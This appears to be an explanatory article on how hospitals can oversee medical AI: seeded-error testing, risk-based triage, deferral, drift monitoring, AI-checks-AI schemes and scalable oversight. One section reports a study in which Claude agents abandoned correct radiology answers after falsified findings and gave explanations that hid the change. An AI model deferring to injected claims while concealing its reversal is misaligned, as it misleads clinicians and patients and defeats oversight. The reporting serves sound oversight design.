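### Faster drafts and the reviewer's time

AI drafts could make room for more careful review if they saved the reviewer time. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial measured this for echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. An AI or a person drafted each report, and a cardiologist then corrected and finalised it. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the results, which the researchers presented in November 2026. Cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones.

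*AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports that the cardiologists could not tell which drafts were the AI's. Their beliefs about machines are therefore very unlikely to have made them check the AI's drafts more or less carefully than the others.

Cardiologists took 274 seconds to review an AI's draft report, compared with 282 seconds for a draft by a sonographer, the technician who performs the scan. Over 10,000 reports, those eight seconds add up to 22 hours. The trial's other comparison gives a saving of 650 hours, based on an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft and an estimated 8.5 minutes for a report without AI. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Medical News Today that the 8.5 minutes is an estimate for writing a report from scratch. Cardiologists often start from a sonographer's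 draft instead. The AI may well save the sonographer's time, but it saves the cardiologist very little, and the cardiologist's time limits how many reports the hospital can check.

The equal rates of change also leave out some differences. A change to any of 15 findings counted as substantial, even a one-grade change in the severity of a leaking valve. The AI did better at judging how well the heart pumps and worse at judging aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Tadwalkar is more worried about aortic stenosis, because a patient whose narrowing is underestimated may not get a new valve in time. The AI's drafts needed about as many changes as the sonographers' drafts, but more than drafts by other cardiologists.

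Nobody independently established which drafts were wrong, so these counts of changes can't provide a catch rate.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A hospital can measure what share of AI errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes among real outputs. Airport security has done something similar for years. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message telling the screener it was a test.

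If a hospital seeds 100 errors in a month and its doctors catch 30, its best estimate of the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. This interval rules out a catch rate of 70%, but it is too wide to show whether a new screen layout has raised the rate from 30% to 35%. With 400 seeded errors and 120 catches, the interval narrows to about 26% to 35%. For a single doctor who catches 3 out of 10, the interval is 11% to 60%, so the hospital shouldn't use such a test to rank doctors.

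The result depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. The clinicians in the paediatric trial would have scored about 76% with nine unsupported statements for every wrong abbreviation, but about 33% with the ratio reversed. The hospital should therefore first compare some unedited drafts with patients' records to learn which errors its AI makes, then plant those errors in similar proportions.

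A seeded error must never reach a patient. To prevent this, the system can keep the original draft and show the doctor an altered copy. As soon as the doctor signs, the system reveals the error and restores the correct text, keeping the doctor's other edits. Until then, it holds back any prescription, referral or letter that depends on the draft. The doctor could still act on the error before signing, for instance by telling a patient the wrong dose over the phone. The hospital can leave urgent cases and drug doses out of the live test and cover them in practice sessions using old cases, but it will then know least about how well its doctors catch the most dangerous errors in their ordinary work.

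The doctors should know that these tests happen, even if they don't know when. If this makes them read every draft more carefully, patients benefit, and the measured catch rate is accurate for as long as the tests go on, though doctors may catch fewer errors once the tests stop. It is worse if doctors learn to recognise the seeded errors, perhaps because these always appear in the list of medicines. The measured rate will then rise while the doctors catch no more real errors than before. To check for this, the hospital can have a second clinician search a sample of signed drafts for real errors, and compare the catch rate for real errors with the rate for seeded ones.

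Seeded errors should also be rare, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. In the example, 100 seeds a month would add about 12% to the errors the doctors encounter, probably too few to change how they read. Adding 100 in a single week would raise that week's errors by half. Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To learn the false override rate, someone still has to look at what the doctors changed in correct drafts.

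### Sending people to the riskiest cases

Hospitals can also give some outputs more attention than others. The best evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%.

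Some cancers are found between two screenings, sometimes because everyone missed them the first time. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the single readings missed more cancers. Counting interval cancers is a way to measure missed errors without planting errors, though it takes about two years.

The trial tested the arrangement as a whole. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so those marks, as well as the way the radiologists divided their attention, may have helped them find the additional cancers. The trial doesn't show how often the single reader of a low-risk scan caught a mistake in the software's score.

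Whether the same approach would work for the 10,000 drafts depends on how well a program can predict where the errors are. Suppose it picks out 1,000 drafts as risky, the doctors spend all of their 167 hours on those, at ten minutes each, and this raises their catch rate from 30% to 70%. If the risky drafts contain 60% of the errors, the doctors catch 84 a week instead of 60. If they contain only 20%, the doctors catch 28, fewer than if they had spread their time evenly. The approach catches more errors only if the risky drafts contain more than about 43% of them. To estimate that share, the doctors have to keep reviewing some of the "safe" drafts, chosen at random. That sample must be fairly large because errors in the safe drafts are rare. When the risky drafts contain 60% of the errors, fewer than one in 100 of the others has one.

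Hodson (2026), in *Peer-Reviewed Study*, describes a more drastic version from UltraSight, a company that sells AI for heart ultrasound. Students with four hours of training scanned 496 patients with the AI's guidance. The AI then read the scans, and physicians looked only at those it found abnormal or could not interpret, 15.1% of the total. The company reports high accuracy in detecting a weakly pumping heart. But in routine use, by design, physicians would catch none of the abnormal scans that the AI wrongly called normal. That may be acceptable if these errors are rare enough, and only a study like this one, in which experts check the AI's readings, can show how rare they are.

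### Making the AI defer

A program can also decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the case to an expert. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues for this in diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. One criterion for the diagnosis is that plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. A program might calculate a 52% chance that a cell is a plasma cell. Most programs would label it a plasma cell without showing the pathologist how close the decision was. Enough labels like that could raise a patient's plasma cell percentage above the 10% threshold and make chemotherapy more likely.

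Deferring a case to the expert has an advantage over showing a low confidence score, because the expert sees no wrong suggestion. In the small British eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark than they did when reading the same scans without it. If the program had openly declined to read those scans, the readers might have done nearly as well as they did alone.

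The method can't help with errors that the program makes confidently, and Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Pathologists may also slowly lose the skill they need to judge hard cells if the AI takes over the routine ones and they see fewer of them. Gitau therefore wants hospitals to maintain pathologists' skills even where the AI could handle the volume. The paper offers no data on how fast such skills fade, and the Polish colonoscopy study is only weak evidence that they do.

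A hospital that adopts deferral also has to decide how low the program's confidence must be before it defers a case. A cautious setting sends more cases to people, which brings back the problem of volume. The hospital could choose the setting that defers about as many cases as its experts can review properly. But if the program's confidence then falls, for example after a change of scanner, the number of deferred cases will jump, and the hospital will need someone free to read them.

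### Reviewing after the conversation

The physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston watched every chat live, which takes at least as much of a doctor's time as talking to the patient. In 2025, Google researchers tested a less demanding arrangement. A version of AMIE interviewed patients but could not give them individual medical advice. It wrote up each case with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician later reviewed and edited the write-up and decided what to tell the patient.

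The study used 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians did the same interviews under the same restriction, and another physician reviewed their work too. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

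The final decisions may have been better simply because the drafts were better, so the study doesn't show that the reviewers caught many errors. The human groups were also at a disadvantage, because clinicians can normally give advice when they take a history. But this division of work is a promising way for physicians to oversee more patients. If an interview takes 20 minutes and its review takes five (invented figures), a physician can review 12 cases an hour instead of interviewing three patients.

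A physician who reads only the AI's summary may take it to be complete and miss something the AI never asked about. With a transcript, the physician can see that a question is missing and call the patient. The arrangement also suits only patients who can wait, so the program has to identify those who can't and pass them to a person at once.

### Looking for patterns across decisions

A clinician who sees one output at a time will have trouble noticing when a program starts to fail. In the heart-sound experiment, most participants did not notice even when the AI was wrong every time. A hospital that tracks a program across thousands of decisions can detect much smaller changes in its performance.

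If doctors normally disagree with a program in 5% of cases and a software update raises this to 6%, a doctor with 50 cases a week will disagree an average of 3 times a week instead of 2.5, and won't notice the change. Across a hospital's 10,000 cases a week, disagreements will rise from about 500 to about 600. Chance alone would normally move that number by only about 22 either way, so the hospital would have good reason to investigate within a week.

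Tracking how often doctors disagree with the program works only if they disagree more when it gets worse. If they tend to go along with it, a failing program may produce hardly any more disagreements than a good one. To avoid this, the hospital can have doctors answer before seeing the program's output in a few per cent of cases, chosen at random. This provides an independent comparison and takes little extra time. Breaking the numbers down by scanner, clinic and type of patient also helps, because a fault that affects only one clinic may not show in the total.

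Counting how often doctors disagree with a program can't reveal an error that both have made from the start. If they all overlook the same early sign of a disease, the number of disagreements will stay steady. Only later information, such as a biopsy or a second visit, can expose such an error.

### A second AI as the checker

Computers can read 10,000 drafts without getting tired, so a second AI could check the first. Suppose the second AI flags 90% of the 200 wrong drafts, missing only 20, and mistakenly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct ones. The doctors then have 670 drafts to review instead of 10,000. About 27% of those contain an error, so the doctors also have a good reason to read them closely.

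That calculation assumes that the second AI is just as good at finding the first one's errors as it would be at finding any others. But the two programs may have learned from similar texts or may both misread the same mumbled word in a recording. Suppose half of the 200 errors have a cause that the two programs share, and the second AI misses all of those:

| | Errors that pass one AI checker | Errors that pass two AI checkers |
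|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 20 | 2 |
| Half of the errors have a shared cause | 110 | 101 |

A second checker removes nine tenths of the remaining errors if the checkers share no causes of error, but fewer than one in ten with the shared causes, and a third would then remove almost none. Agreement between several AIs is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. It is realistic to assume that errors are shared. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

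Human reviewers also share blind spots, but a doctor who has met the patient has information that no program reading the same recording can have. A second AI would be more useful if it too used a different source, such as laboratory results or pharmacy records.

An AI checker can also defer to the information it is supposed to check. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested this in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, using four of Anthropic's Claude models as agents, meaning they could use other programs. Each agent answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then received a finding that contradicted the right answer and answered again. The false finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent could use or in a sentence quoted from a radiologist.

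| | Right answers given up after the tool's false finding | Right answers given up after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Strongest model (Claude Opus 5) | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

In 16 of 18 cases, the strongest model gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, so its apparent scepticism may only mean that it ignored the tool. Ignoring a tool keeps a checker from being misled by false findings, but also from learning from true ones.

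Roy and colleagues warn that the models may not have been deferring to doctors as such, because the two kinds of finding differed in how they reached the agent as well as in their source. The agent had to request the tool's finding as data, while the radiologist's finding was ordinary prose in the message to the agent. The model might have deferred to any statement placed there. With 20 cases and models from a single company, the experiment can show that such deference happens, but not how common it is. In the comparable experiment with human doctors by Gaube and colleagues, labelling wrong advice as an AI's or a radiologist's made no clear difference.

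The agents' explanations made the problem harder to detect because they rarely mentioned that the new finding conflicted with the first answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the normal dome shape of the diaphragm on a chest X-ray. After receiving the false finding, it reported that the dome was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. A human reading only the second explanation would see a confident description of the image and no sign that the answer had changed. Telling the agents to check the tool's findings against the image seemed to help the weaker models, though the improvement could be due to chance.

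Everett and colleagues had seen something similar when GPT-4 repeated doctors' diagnoses despite instructions to disregard them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from an AI should therefore get the AI's answer before showing it anyone else's, and store that first answer where a reviewer can see it.

### When the AI checks the clinician

The two can also swap roles, so that the clinician decides and the AI looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult in this way. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe it as a safety net for clinicians. The tool reads the notes during the visit and shows a green signal if it found no problem, yellow if it has some advice, and red if it found something critical. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes'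 to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow signal prompted the clinician to listen to his heart, and she heard the sound of what turned out to be a heart defect.

In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Muriuki (2025) in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients were better off, in a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present.

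Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found the 23% decrease with the AI that Michigan Public reports. The true effect on the odds of failure could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. One of the researchers said failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

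Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Part of this difference may come from better note-taking, since the tool comments on what clinicians write. The rate of antibiotic prescriptions for patients with fever did not clearly change.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians must have followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of these, because they ignored it in only 232 cases overall. At most 82 cases can have involved advice that the experts didn't rate as safe and appropriate. So in at least 400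 cases, clinicians seem to have had good advice but acted on only part of it, and done less than the experts thought the patient needed.

The AI found problems faster than the clinicians dealt with them. This is a different failure from automation bias, and it fits better with the view that people make too little use of AI. Distrust is one possible reason, but clinicians in the network may also see five or six patients an hour, and the notes may not record that a patient could not afford a test.

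This arrangement has clear advantages at scale. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, so checking 10,000 visits would cost roughly $400, and consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without it. A clinician who has already examined the patient can also test the AI's objection against what they saw. If the AI misses something, the patient still gets the care the clinician would have given anyway, as long as the clinician doesn't start treating a green signal as proof that all is well. But the arrangement saves no clinician time, so it wouldn't meet the needs of a hospital that bought AI to replace some of its doctors' work.

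### When the AI knows more than its supervisor

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems that are too numerous or too capable for people to check unaided. In care, the main difficulty so far has been the number of outputs. A radiologist could check any one of the German programme's mammograms thoroughly, but doesn't have time to check them all that way. Patients' later health often shows whether the AI was right, which gives care an advantage over fields where nobody can tell. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, and an interval cancer can show that a screening result was wrong.

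The other difficulty is starting to appear in diagnosis. Microsoft's system diagnosed very difficult cases correctly more than twice as often as generalist physicians did, so a generalist reviewing its answers will often see a correct diagnosis that they would not have reached themselves. They can still check whether the AI has the patient's test results right and whether the treatment would be dangerous with the patient's other medicines, but they can't reliably judge the diagnosis by asking whether they would have made it.

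Seeded errors are also less informative in this situation, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. A hospital that relies on its own doctors can therefore test only for mistakes that those doctors understand. It can test for somewhat more by using old cases in which a biopsy, an operation or a post-mortem has settled the diagnosis, including cases the doctors misdiagnosed at the time. If reviewers accept the AI's wrong answers in these tests as often as its right ones, their sign-off makes them accountable for the decisions but does not make the decisions more accurate.

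Patients' later health can also show how well doctors supervised the AI in current cases, but only slowly. Counting interval cancers takes two years, and some treatments take longer than that to fail. A hospital that replaces its AI every year will often have stopped using a program by the time it learns how well its doctors supervised it.
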